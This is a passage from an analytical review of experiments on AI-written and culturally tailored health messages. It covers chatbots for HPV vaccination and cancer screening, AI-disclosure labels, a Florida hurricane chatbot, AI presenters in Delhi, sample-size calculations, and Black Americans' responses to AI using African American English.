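| Material | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
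|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | +13.5 points | +6.1 | +5.9 |
| Standard chatbot | +12.1 | +3.3 (not significant) | +3.7 (not significant) |
| Conversational chatbot | +8.4 | +3.8 | +3.0 (not significant) |

The chatbots did no better than an existing government leaflet, and the conversational one did significantly worse at first. The researchers add that only the leaflet had a lasting effect. That conclusion is uncertain, because after 45 days the leaflet and the chatbots differed by only two or three points, which could easily be due to chance.

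"Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. His point explains some of the more favorable results in other studies. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* tested conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. According to Sehgal and colleagues, the chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate against HPV more than a CDC brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot, which may account for some of its advantage.

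None of the materials in the Pennsylvania trial clearly increased vaccination. But only 82 parents had reported a vaccinated child by day 45, too few to compare across four groups. The estimate for the standard chatbot is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of vaccination to more than triple the odds. Forty-five days is also a short time to book an appointment for a reluctant teenager.

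In a school-based trial in China, two weeks of access to a chatbot changed parents' behaviour but not their stated willingness to vaccinate. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports that 49.1% of parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional about vaccinating their daughters, compared with 17.6% of parents who got usual care. According to the colorectal paper, the chatbot also roughly tripled the share who got the vaccine or booked an appointment. Willingness fell slightly in both groups, by about the same amount, so measuring only intentions would have missed the chatbot's effect on behaviour. Perhaps the chatbot mostly helped already willing parents to act. Because the comparison was with usual care, the trial doesn't show whether two weeks of written reminders would have worked as well. It also has no results for American racial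 or ethnic groups.

Parents in the Pennsylvania trial rated the standard chatbot as more empathetic than the government material, but it was no more persuasive. The chatbots also led some people to quit, with 72 people in the two chatbot groups opening the survey and leaving without answering the main question, compared with 20 in the other two groups. People who weren't being paid would probably leave sooner.

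The HPV sample was 80% White and included 129 Black parents, about 30 to 40 in most trial groups. The researchers used British census-style ethnic categories, which had no Hispanic option. They found no significant difference between White and other parents in how well the materials worked, but the "other" group had only 254 people from three countries. An agency can't tell from this trial whether a chatbot would work better or worse than a leaflet for Black mothers in Alabama.

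Broader research also suggests that AI and people are about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with nearly 54,000 participants. AI and human communicators did equally well at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing intentions. Because the meta-analysis dates from 2023, few of those experiments can have used models as good as GPT-4, let alone current ones. It is unclear from the summary whether the results varied by race.

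### What personal details add

AI's main attraction may be that it can write a different message for everyone, but the colorectal trial can't show whether this personalisation helps, because it had no AI message without the personal details. When the researchers asked people who had found the single AI message convincing why, 19 mentioned personalisation or relevance, and 34 mentioned motivation and reassurance. These comments are a reason to test personalisation properly, but they are weak evidence that it helps, because people are not very good at knowing what persuaded them.

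The paper prints one complete message, which GPT-4.1 wrote for a 48-year-old conservative man in a suburb. The message has a section headed "Conservative Values" and presents screening as a way to protect "faith, family, freedom". The model based these values on his political label; nobody had asked him whether he was religious or had a family.

This resembles deep tailoring, but it starts from a stereotype instead of the reader's own answers. Some conservative readers would probably like it, and others would find it patronising. If the researchers had put "Black" in the prompt, the model could have made similar assumptions about church and family, which is the "ethnic glossing" Braithwaite and Resnicow warned against. Two clinicians checked a sample of the trial's AI text and found all of it accurate and clinically appropriate, but such a check is unlikely to catch a wrong guess about someone's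 values.

The HPV chatbots had better information because the model received each parent's top-rated reason for not vaccinating, such as worry about side effects, before the conversation. The conversations were therefore tailored to individuals, but they had no advantage over a leaflet written for a whole country. The trial didn't include an untailored chatbot, which might have done worse than the tailored ones.

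An analysis of the HPV conversations found that parents ended up less willing to vaccinate after chats with more personalised empathy, and more willing after chats that referred to trusted experts or to protecting the community. A chatbot responds to what people say, so a parent who keeps objecting will get more sympathy than one who agrees at once. As the researchers also point out, the finding therefore doesn't show that empathy made parents less willing.

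Outside health, the colorectal paper cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in online debates when it had basic demographic information about the people it was debating. This comparison doesn't show how much the demographic information contributed to GPT-4's advantage.

It is therefore still unknown how much demographic details add to the benefit of AI-written health messages, and there is no strong reason to expect a large gain. Tailored print materials had only a small average effect, even though much of that tailoring used people's beliefs and habits, which are more informative than their age or postcode. A trial comparing personalised and unpersonalised messages from the same model would need about 700 people per group to detect an effect that small, and the colorectal trial had a little over 200.

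### When readers learn that AI was involved

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues ran the largest of the experiments on disclosing AI use, with 1,500 US adults in December 2024. Each person saw four posts from the CDC's Instagram account, on melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts. Some participants saw a label that read "generated by AI" or "edited by AI", some saw a statement that no AI was involved, and some saw no label. A fifth group saw the posts without a label and then learned that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had chosen not to disclose it.

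Because the posts were identical, the experiment separates the effect of the label from the quality of the writing. Its results therefore won't become outdated as models improve, but they might as people become more familiar with AI.

People who saw an AI label from the start rated the posts 0.18 points less credible on a seven-point scale, but they trusted the CDC as much as before. People who learned about the AI use afterwards trusted the CDC about half a point less. That drop is partly a reaction to concealment, since the news reports accused the agency of hiding something. An agency that never thought to mention a drafting tool might lose less trust.

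Early labels also reduced learning. They cut the odds of answering a question correctly by 17%. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average, and a cut of that size would lower this to about 76%, a loss of roughly a quarter of one question out of eight. Long and colleagues overstate the result when they write that people who saw a label knew 17% less of the content. The loss is still worth avoiding, and distraction alone doesn't explain it, because people who saw a badge that looked the same but denied AI use learned as much as people who saw no badge.

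Whether the label said that AI had "edited" or "generated" the post made no significant difference. Long and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Altay and Gilardi, who found that labels did harm mainly because readers assumed AI had done everything. The harm disappeared when the label's readers were given an explanation of AI's limited role. Changing one verb may not be enough to convey that the role was limited. A sentence such as "A nurse at your clinic checked this message, which AI helped to draft" might work better, though none of these experiments tested it.

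People don't seem to predict their own reactions well. At the end of their survey, Gullison and Fu revealed that ChatGPT had edited half the messages and asked participants how knowing this would affect their opinion of a message. Of 138 people, 122 answered positively. Some may have answered out of politeness, and online workers may like AI more than most people do. An agency shouldn't use answers like these to decide that an AI label is harmless.

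#### Two studies that seem to disagree

Smaller experiments have found that an AI label lowers ratings of the speaker but not of the message. In *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults* (Alber, Askay and colleagues, 2025), 500 people watched a video in which an AI-voiced narrator described becoming addicted to flavoured vapes, followed by a call to end the sale of flavoured tobacco. After the video, the researchers told some viewers that the narrator was AI and others, falsely, that it was human. The rest were told that the source was unknown or were told nothing about it. Viewers who were told the narrator was AI gave it an average rating of 3.25 out of 5, compared with 3.65 from those told it was human. Ratings of the video's credibility and effectiveness did not differ significantly.

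*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports an experiment with 480 smokers, most of whom read a 500-word message by ChatGPT 3.5 about lesser-known harms of smoking, such as blindness and gum disease. The introduction attributed the campaign either to AI or to "a coalition of leading smoking cessation experts and creative writers". Readers rated the experts as more credible (5.85 out of 7) than AI (5.49). The attribution had no significant effect on how persuasive they found the message, how much they argued with it, how they saw their risks or whether they planned to quit.

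Converting the results to standard deviations removes some of the conflict with Long and colleagues.

| Study | What people rated | Approximate change with an AI label | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | The posts, labelled from the start | −0.2 | Yes |
| Long and colleagues | The CDC's trustworthiness, posts labelled from the start | 0 | No |
| Long and colleagues | The CDC's trustworthiness, after it had hidden its use of AI | −0.4 | Yes |
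| Alber and colleagues | The video's message, compared with a "human" narrator | −0.2 | No |
| Alber and colleagues | The narrator, compared with a "human" narrator | −0.4 | Yes |
| *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* | The source of the campaign, compared with experts | −0.3 | Yes |

The message lost about as much credibility in Alber and colleagues' video study as in the much larger CDC experiment. But the video study had only 254 people in the two relevant groups, too few to distinguish a loss of this size from chance, so its null result is no reason to think that labels leave credibility unchanged.

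The remaining disagreement is about how people rate the source, and it probably depends on whether AI is the author or a tool. In the CDC experiment, people rated an agency they already knew, which had openly used some software. In the other two, they rated the AI as narrator or as creator of the campaign. This was a particular problem for the video, whose narrator claimed to have been addicted. Viewers who believe the speaker is a machine know the story never happened to it, so a low score for being "genuine" seems fair. A culturally tailored message that talks about "our elders" would have the same problem.

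The smoking study's null result for intentions can also be explained by the messages themselves. None of them made smokers significantly more likely to plan to quit than an essay on how tobacco plants grow, so there was no significant persuasive effect for an AI label to reduce.

These losses of credibility are small, but an AI label reduced the credibility of a CDC post by about as much as cultural tailoring increased persuasion in the cancer studies. Credibility and persuasion are different outcomes, so one effect can't be subtracted from the other. In the colorectal trial, the chatbot group knew they were talking to AI and became as interested in stool tests as people who read an unlabelled AI message, which suggests that people can still be persuaded when they know the source is AI. But an agency that uses AI to do more tailoring, and says so, could lose some of the credibility it hoped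 to gain.

None of the three disclosure experiments reports whether Black or Hispanic participants reacted differently. Alber and colleagues used race and Latinx identity only as control variables. Their sample had 64 Black and 90 Latinx participants spread over four groups, so they could have detected only very large differences. Long and colleagues acknowledge that groups with different levels of trust in health authorities may react differently.

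The late disclosure result most needs repeating with Black participants. A federal health agency hiding something from the public will remind some readers of the Tuskegee syphilis study. Black participants' trust could fall by more than the half point seen in the general sample, or by less because they trusted the CDC less to begin with.

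## Experiments with culturally tailored messages made by AI

In *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked a model to write hurricane advice for particular cultures, which none of the AI experiments described so far did. In February and March 2024 they recruited 441 adults in Florida (150 Black, 143 Hispanic and 148 White) through an online research platform. Participants imagined that forecasters expected a hurricane within weeks and spent at least five minutes asking a chatbot how to prepare.

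The chatbots ran on a version of GPT-4 that is now many generations old and were instructed to act as a member of a Florida emergency management team. Participants knew from the start that they would be talking to GPT-4, so the study tests tailoring by a sender known to be an AI.

### A chatbot given the user's race

The researchers varied the chatbot's tone and whether it tailored its advice. The informal version used casual language, acronyms and emojis, while the formal version used the style of an official agency. Colloquial language made up 18.9% of the informal text and 0.3% of the formal text.

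The software tailored the chatbot by inserting each participant's self-reported race or ethnicity into the model's standing instructions. These told the model to adapt its "language, tone, slang, acronyms, emojis" to that group and to address the common needs of the group's communities in Florida. With Black and Hispanic users, the tailored chatbot took a culturally familiar name, suggested culturally relevant items for the emergency kit, acknowledged the community's concerns and stressed family unity. It also offered Hispanic users a choice of languages. Lananna adds in *Can AI be used for crisis communication?* that it would direct Latinx users to Hispanic churches or community centres. The generic chatbot gave ordinary hurricane advice.

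In response to a pilot test with 40 people, the researchers told the chatbots to focus on giving information instead of promising actions such as dialling 911, and to start in English before offering another language.

Although each conversation was different, this is closer to group targeting than to individual tailoring, because the model initially knew only the user's race or ethnicity. It would have received the same instructions for a Haitian American in Miami and a Black woman whose family has lived in Jacksonville for generations. Zhao and colleagues recommend separate prompts for communities such as Haitian Americans. They also acknowledge that the chatbots had no current local data, such as which nearby shelters were open, and sometimes just sent people to official websites. Such data would probably help people more than a familiar name when a hurricane is coming.

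### A big change in the text and a small one in its readers

The tailoring changed the text. GPT-4 scored the conversations on five features, such as whether the chatbot had a culturally familiar name or offered other languages. The tailored chatbots averaged 3.76 out of 5 and the generic ones 0.86 (d = 2.57). Since the checklist covered much of what the prompt had asked for, the result mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. Three people also coded 20 of the conversations, and their judgments agreed fairly well with GPT-4's.

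Participants' relevance ratings differed much less than the amount of cultural material did. On average, Black and Hispanic participants rated the information's relevance to their community 3.73 out of 5 for the tailored chatbot and 3.38 for the generic one (d = 0.32). If scores follow a bell curve, the average tailored conversation contained more cultural material than 99% of the generic ones, but the average person who had a tailored conversation gave a higher relevance rating than only 63% of those who had a generic one.

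Zhao and colleagues suggest that using similar prompts for every group may have introduced stereotypes, or that the tailoring was mostly superficial. The experiment can't show which, because the tailored chatbot combined surface features, such as slang and a name, with deeper ones, such as family values. The topic may also have limited the effect. Every household in Florida needs water, batteries and a way to evacuate, so generic advice was already fairly relevant to everyone.

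The study's public claims are stronger than this. Lananna quotes the lead author as saying that people perceived the tailored chatbots "as more credible, more friendly", but the evidence for this is indirect. Being assigned to the tailored chatbot raised perceived tailoring by 0.21 points, and each extra point of perceived tailoring went with 0.14 points more credibility on a seven-point scale. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.03 points. In the analysis of Black and Hispanic participants only, perceived tailoring affected credibility through friendliness, and the same kind of multiplication gives about 0.07 points. Credibility scores had a standard deviation of 1.00, so even the larger figure is well below the average effect of 0.24 for culturally tailored cancer messages. Strangely, the written results omit the simplest test, whether average credibility differed between the tailored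 and generic chatbots.

The researchers randomised who got the tailored chatbot, but not who found it relevant. Someone who likes chatbots, or who trusts her county government, may rate a chatbot highly on relevance, friendliness and credibility. Perceived tailoring would then predict credibility even if the tailoring had no effect. The same problem affects the reported links from perceived tailoring to how prepared people felt and to their intentions to seek and share information.

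Another flaw in the full-sample analysis is that all the White participants got the generic chatbot, on the grounds that standard disaster advice already fits their culture. Everyone with a tailored chatbot was therefore Black or Hispanic, while about half the people with a generic one were White, so any difference between the chatbots could partly reflect race. The analysis of the 293 Black and Hispanic participants avoids this problem and deserves more weight. But it combines Black and Hispanic participants, with only about 70 to 80 people from each group using each kind of chatbot.

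The evidence for a formal tone is also weaker than it seems. Zhao and colleagues advise agencies to use mainly a formal tone because it raised credibility by 0.58 points, but that figure compares people who found the chatbots equally friendly. People found the formal chatbots a full point less friendly, and each point of friendliness went with 0.45 points of credibility, so the net gain is only about 0.13. The effects on sharing information with friends and family nearly cancel out, with a reported gain of 0.17 through credibility and a loss of 0.18 through friendliness. The tailored prompt also asked for suitable slang, which is awkward in a formal chatbot, and experiments on AI and dialect suggest that slang has its own risks.

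The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Can Help Diverse Communities Prepare for Florida Hurricanes* claims more than the experiment can support. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show that chatbots improved preparedness. It also had no human-written version, so it can't show whether tailoring earns an AI more or less credibility than it would earn a person. Participants rated the chatbots as highly credible, averaging 5.92 out of 7. That is encouraging, but people who sign up for online research and agree to talk to a chatbot may be more trusting than the residents emergency agencies struggle most to reach.

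### Giving the tools to the community

In the Florida study, researchers wrote the prompts and the model generated the messages. An agency could instead let community members use AI to make their own message. *Community Voices Matter* (Ritchwood, 2025) tested a COVID-19 prevention video that came out of two open calls for ideas and a "designathon", an intensive design contest. The designers used generative AI tools to turn their ideas into digital material without needing technical skills. The trial randomly assigned 546 African American adults to watch either this video or an expert-designed one that had circulated widely during the pandemic.

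Viewers found the community's video more relatable, motivating and attention-grabbing, and thought it more likely to affect behaviour. They were no more likely to agree with its message or recommend it. They expected the community's video to appeal more to young people and the expert video to appeal more to adults.

These results are promising for community-made messages, but they don't show whether AI helped or hurt. The videos differed in who designed them, in whether AI tools were involved, and presumably in narrator, script and style. The community might have made an equally good or better video without AI, and AI might have produced an equally popular one without the community. Separating the effects of AI and community design would take at least two more videos, one made by the community without AI and one made by outsiders with AI. Even then, with only one video of each kind, a good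 joke or a likeable narrator could explain the result. Some viewers may also have been tired of the expert video, which had already circulated widely.

Ritchwood concludes that community participation may strengthen trust, but the reported outcomes are ratings of the narrator's relatability, appeal, motivation, attention and likely impact, none of which measures trust in the sender.

The experiment with Somali American adolescents comes closer to isolating the effect of tailoring, because AI helped make every version. *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* reports that 230 people aged 11 to 19 in Minnesota each watched one of four one-minute video ads for an online programme that teaches teenagers to think critically about food advertising. Two ads were culturally tailored, and two resembled the health messages these teenagers said they usually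 saw. Each kind had one version for younger teenagers and one for older ones.

A researcher drafted the scripts with ChatGPT and produced the ads with the AI features of CapCut, a video editor. Five Somali Americans, two of them teenagers, commented on scripts, chose the characters' skin tone, voice and clothing, or reviewed drafts. All the ads together took about two months to make, and the teenagers each received $50 for roughly two hours' work.

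The cultural versions did better on three of the four outcomes. They raised ratings of personal relevance by 0.23 points out of 5, liking by 0.69 out of 9 and intention to use the programme by 0.38 out of 7, although the result for intention was only borderline significant. Each effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, similar to the effects of culturally tailored messages written by people. Cultural tailoring did not lead teenagers to write down more thoughts about the ad, as it should have if it worked by making them think harder. Tailoring by age made no significant difference.

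"Culturally tailored" has a broad meaning in this study. The researchers built the tailored ads around what the teenagers said they wanted, including humour, entertainment, a credible source and evidence for claims. They built the typical ads around what the teenagers said they usually got, including exaggerated language. Most teenagers of any background would probably prefer the first kind, so some of the 0.3 may come from the ads being better rather than from their being tailored to Somali teenagers.

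A follow-up analysis found that cultural tailoring raised intentions more among teenagers who identified more strongly as Somali. This fits the earlier evidence on who benefits, but the average Somali identity score was 3.84 out of 4, so the finding depends on the few teenagers who identified less strongly.

The low cost weakens Balci and colleagues' case against adapting online programmes, though the Somali American team still had to do the checking. The experiment didn't include an ad made only by people or only by AI, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

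Some people may dislike a message even when members of their community helped write it. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) showed 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 animated previews of a chatbot that invites women to book a mammogram (*A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design of a culturally tailored…*). They avoided language models because of the risk of misinformation and bias, and wrote the script with Cierra Sisters, a Black breast cancer organisation. Four versions featured a Black woman called Ebony, who was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor and either direct or polite. A control version gave facts without a name, face or friendly wording.

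Women trusted the doctor versions slightly more than the control, with averages of 3.71 and 3.53 out of 5, a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations. However, trust did not differ significantly across all five versions. Many women liked seeing a Black woman on the screen. But some thought the character was a stereotype, even though a Black focus-group participant had suggested her name and the founder of Cierra Sisters had chosen her picture. One woman thought "Dr. Melissa" or "Dr. Joan" would have been just as effective. Others objected to statistics that compared Black and White women without explaining the causes of the differences.

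This chatbot's small gain gives a rough idea of what carefully prepared human writing can achieve with this audience, and AI-written messages would not have to achieve much to match it. Part of that gain could come from warmth rather than culture, because the control version had neither. A language model asked for a relatable Black doctor could easily produce another Dr Ebony, and if no community group were involved, the choice might go unquestioned.

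### When people and AI write for the same culture

The Florida and Minnesota experiments used AI throughout and varied the tailoring. A study in the United Arab Emirates, *Comparing AI and human-generated health messages in an Arabic cultural context* (Hussain, Schmälzle and colleagues, 2025), instead varied whether AI or people wrote the messages. It used 15 road-safety messages from GPT-4 and 15 by people, all meant to suit the local culture. The researchers prompted GPT-4 with cultural cues, and the human writers drew on family, responsibility and religious principles. The 186 participants, mostly young people recruited through universities, rated all 30 messages on pictures of billboards without knowing who had written each one.

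| Rating out of 5 | Human-written average | AI-written average | Spread between human messages (SD) | Spread between AI messages (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.08 | 3.89 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Quality | 4.12 | 4.04 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The human messages were significantly clearer, but the difference in quality could easily be due to chance. The human messages had an advantage because three of the researchers wrote 45 and kept the best 15, whereas GPT-4 wrote only the 15 it was asked for.

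The spread of ratings matters more than the averages because a campaign that tests its messages will use the best one. GPT-4's messages were all about equally good, while the human set included many of the best and worst. If ratings follow a bell curve, the clearest of 15 human messages would score around 4.6 and the clearest of 15 AI messages around 4.1. An agency with no time to test messages might prefer the AI, since it is less likely to produce a bad one.

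In this study, a native speaker translated all the messages into Arabic after the researchers had selected them, and the billboards showed both languages. Participants were therefore not judging GPT-4's own Arabic, so the study provides less evidence about writing in Arabic than its title suggests. An agency can't learn from this experiment whether a model can write directly in Spanish for Hispanic patients.

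Hussain and colleagues also tested messages aimed at migrant workers, young drivers or women drivers, and found no effect of targeting. They suggest that targeting may add little to short, clear billboard messages, which seems right, since a message like "Don't text and drive" is hard to improve by mentioning the reader's occupation.

Researchers compared 120 health messages from Kenya and Nigeria, 40 generated by AI and 80 from health ministries and other organisations. According to Gavi's *Vaccines and motherhood*, the AI messages contained more cultural references, but these were often shallow and sometimes wrong. One AI-written post told young Kenyans to be "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!" The researchers judged the messages themselves, so the study doesn't show what young Kenyans thought of the post. It does suggest that counting cultural references, as the Florida checklist did, is a poor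 way to judge whether a message fits its audience.

### Changing only the face

The cleanest experiment is in *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (Rani, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The study included 434 women with low literacy in a poor district of Delhi. The researchers interviewed local health workers to list ten common false beliefs, such as that vaccines cause infertility or that childlessness is a curse. They then used AI to generate two twelve-minute videos from the same Hindi script. One video's presenter, "Ganga Devi", looked like a health worker from the women's own community, while the other's, "Amy", looked Western. Both introduced themselves as artificial health assistants.

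The researchers scored beliefs from −1 for fully accepting the misinformation to +1 for fully rejecting it. Women who watched the local-looking presenter gained 0.12 points, and those who watched Amy gained 0.06. After adjusting for each group's starting score, the local-looking presenter's advantage was 0.10 points (d = 0.31).

That is about as large as the effects of full cultural tailoring elsewhere, though it came from changing only a face, a name and a setting. It also depends on adjusting for the women's initial beliefs. The group with the local presenter happened to start out with more accurate beliefs, and the unadjusted difference between the two groups' gains, 0.06 points, is small enough to be due to chance. This adjustment is standard in a randomised trial, so the result is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker than the p-value of .005 implies. The women also watched in groups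 and could see one another's reactions, which tends to make responses within a group more alike. An analysis that treats the women as independent will understate the uncertainty.

Rani and colleagues' headline figure, a 30% reduction in belief in misinformation, is misleading. It comes from comparing the local-presenter group after the video with a control group that saw no video, but more than half of the gap between the groups existed before the video. From where they started, the women who saw the local presenter moved about 15% of the way to fully rejecting the misinformation.

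The advantage also appeared three weeks later, when it was 0.13 points, but not at two weeks, when the women who had watched Amy were slightly, though not significantly, ahead. Beliefs don't usually change like this, and the women's answers were rather inconsistent from one session to the next. Overall, both groups kept their gains for three weeks, but the difference between them appeared in some sessions and not others.

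Improvement was weaker on questions the women hadn't answered before watching, even though the video covered the same beliefs. On these new questions, the two presenters did about equally well, and an analysis that adjusted for each woman's starting point found no benefit from either video. Perhaps the women learned from the earlier questions what to listen for. If so, people who watch such a video without taking a survey first might learn less from it.

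At three weeks, the local presenter's advantage was 0.19 points for beliefs that family and neighbours enforce, such as blaming women for infertility, and 0.04 points for gaps in medical knowledge. Rani and colleagues argue that when a belief is a social norm, seeing a woman like yourself reject it is evidence that the norm is weaker than you thought. If so, a presenter's appearance can produce some of the effect usually credited to deep tailoring. However, the research team sorted the beliefs into the two groups itself, and the pattern did not appear on questions women were answering for the first time.

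An AI-generated presenter also isn't evidence of what real women in Delhi believe. But when interviewers asked whether the presenter was a real person, about half the women thought she was, so they evidently hadn't taken in her disclosure at the start that she wasn't.

#### How far this applies to the United States

The Delhi experiment makes it more plausible that an openly artificial presenter can gain something from looking like her audience, but it gives little idea of how much she would gain among Black or Hispanic Americans. Amy, the presenter described as culturally neutral, was a Western-looking woman speaking Hindi about menstruation, which is not neutral in a Delhi slum. If she distracted viewers, the experiment measured the harm done by a strange presenter as much as the benefit of a familiar one. A White presenter would seem much less strange to a Black viewer in Atlanta.

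The history also differs, because a Black American may have specific reasons to distrust the agency behind the video, and an AI-generated Black presenter could look like an attempt to get around that distrust. The Delhi video came through a local organisation that already taught women to read bus numbers and use a phone. American agencies often lack such a partner, and a presenter who looks like the audience does not replace one.

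The closest American evidence is less positive. *Telehealth and racial disparities in colorectal cancer screening* describes a trial in which 2,267 people received screening advice from a virtual clinician who did or didn't match their race. Matching seemed to raise screening intentions among Black participants and not White ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). In trials of human messengers on video, shared race alone also had little clear effect.

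### Crossing the author with the tailoring

To test whether AI-written tailoring works as well as human-written tailoring, an experiment has to vary both the author and the tailoring. This requires at least four kinds of message, with people and AI each writing a generic and a tailored version. The colorectal screening trial by Sehgal and colleagues had only two of these written messages, a generic page by experts and a tailored message by AI, so it couldn't separate the effect of the author from the effect of tailoring.

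Very few researchers have tested anything like culturally tailored messages made by AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes earlier research in which personalised messages improved only modestly on a well-written generic message from AI. In 2026 the survey organisation NORC's *Evaluating the CommsCompanion AI Tool for Public Health Messaging* compared AI-assisted with traditional health messages among about 1,000 US adults. It didn't vary cultural tailoring, and its public summary doesn't give the results. A representative sample of that size would include only about 120 Black adults.

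*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) has the closest design, although it is about charity, not health. People rated generic, personalised and falsely personalised donation appeals, with humans and language models each writing all three kinds. The AI appeals were more persuasive overall (d = 0.23), but personalised appeals did no better than generic ones.

When the personalisation was false, AI appeals did 0.34 standard deviations worse than their generic versions, while human-written appeals did not do significantly worse. Cultural tailoring may work differently from whatever details these appeals used, but the result is a reason for caution about prompts like the one in Florida. If a model uses a woman's race to write her a message for churchgoers, and she doesn't go to church, the message could do worse than an untailored one.

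#### How many people it would take

Suppose human-written cultural tailoring has an effect of d = 0.24, as in the cancer studies, and AI authorship halves it to 0.12. The experiment then has to detect a difference of 0.12 between two effects, each of which is itself a difference between two groups. Chance variation in all four groups adds to the uncertainty. With an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

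n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.12² ≈ 2,180

or nearly 9,000 in all. This is twice as many per group as it would take to compare only the two tailored versions. That cheaper comparison can't answer the question, because an AI message might do worse simply because AI writes worse messages in general, tailored or not.

| If AI authorship removes | Difference to detect (d) | People per group | People in all |
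|---|---|---|---|
| All of tailoring's benefit | 0.24 | about 540 | about 2,200 |
| Half of it | 0.12 | about 2,200 | about 8,700 |
| A quarter of it | 0.06 | about 8,700 | about 35,000 |

The existing experiments are much too small. Langevin and colleagues planned for 107 women per version, and a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 standard deviations or more. A four-group experiment with 1,000 people could easily mislead readers by seeming to settle the question. It would probably find that tailoring works on average and that whether a person or AI wrote the message made "no significant difference" to its effect, even though the experiment had almost no chance of detecting such a difference.

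Testing the question in one population would take about 9,000 people, so testing it separately in Black and Hispanic adults would take nearly 18,000. A trial that large is feasible, since the larger of the two trials of doctors' COVID-19 videos had that many. Researchers could also reduce the number needed by asking about intentions both before and after the message. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first one roughly halves the required sample.

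Each of the four groups would need many different messages, because human messages varied widely in the road-safety study and a single unusually good or bad one could decide the result. The human writers should be skilled and know the community, and they should get the same facts, length limit and information about the reader as the model. The information about readers should come from their own answers, not from their race. All four groups should also see the same description of who sent the message. Otherwise the experiment couldn't separate the quality of the writing from people's reactions to an AI label, which need their own comparison.

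Health systems are better placed than universities to run this experiment because they already send reminders to many patients and can see who responds. Suppose 30% of patients return a screening kit after a generic reminder, 35% after a tailored one written by a human and 32.5% after a tailored one written by AI. Detecting the difference between the two tailored versions would take about 11,000 patients per group, or 44,000 letters. The outcome would be whether patients returned the kit, so they wouldn't have to fill in a survey about trust.

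## How people respond when AI adopts their dialect or identity

Researchers told their Florida hurricane chatbot to use slang that suited each user's race. That makes sense only if people like hearing a machine speak the way they do, and experiments with Black Americans suggest that many don't.

These experiments mostly concern African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. AAE has its own grammar, so it isn't the same as slang. For example, "she be working late" means she often works late, not that she is at work now. Researchers usually compare AAE with Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in most US schools, media and official writing.

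### Taking advice from a machine that uses AAE

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 Black Americans who said they used and understood African American English (AAE). Each person watched two clips, both under a minute long, from well-known tests of attention, then answered questions about details that most viewers miss, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AI agent offered help in Standard American English after one clip and in AAE after the other, and the researchers varied the order.

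For each question, participants could use the agent's response or work out the answer themselves. They believed they would earn points for accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones. Behavioural reliance was the share of suggestions they accepted.

Participants had to decide without seeing the suggested answer. They saw only its introduction, which combined a friendly phrase such as "I'd be happy to help" with a moderately confident one such as "I would say it's". This is a strange way to get advice, but it meant that participants could judge only the wording. GPT-4 translated the phrases into AAE, and the researchers used ten that at least four out of five online reviewers had recognised as AAE.

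The researchers expected people to rely on and trust the African American English (AAE) agent more, and to find it more satisfying and less frustrating, but all four predictions were wrong.

| Outcome | Difference between agents (d) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12 | Higher for SAE |
| Trust | 0.19 | Higher for SAE |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | Higher for SAE |
| Frustration | 0.21 | Lower for SAE |
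| Preference between the two agents | 0.44 | SAE preferred |
| Feeling of connection with the agent | 0.05 | No significant difference |

The effect on reliance is small, about half the average benefit of cultural tailoring in the cancer studies. A study with 100 participants would probably have missed it. People's stated preference for SAE was much stronger than its effect on their behavior, so an agency that only asked which agent people liked could overestimate how much advice they would reject.

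These figures cover only the 399 people who agreed that the AAE agent was using AAE, so failure to recognise the dialect can't explain why they liked it less. But some of the people excluded may have found the imitation unconvincing, and a health agency's messages would reach people like them too.

The team ran the same experiment with 487 LGBTQ+ people who used Queer slang. These participants found the SAE agent less frustrating, but they trusted the two agents about equally, had no clear preference and felt more connected to the one that used slang. One participant enjoyed "being called diva". So people don't always object when an AI uses their group's language. Basoah and colleagues point out that many people learn AAE from their families as children, whereas people usually pick up Queer slang later. That might make imitation of AAE feel more intrusive, though the experiment didn't test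 this explanation.

### When the imitation is good

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against the simplest explanation, that the AI's AAE was bad. The researchers took the beginnings of remarks Black Americans made in recorded interviews and had three language models continue them in AAE. Black American raters (228 across the study) then judged the models' continuations and the speakers' real ones without knowing which were which. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

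| Statement about the text | Real speakers | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains features of AAE | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
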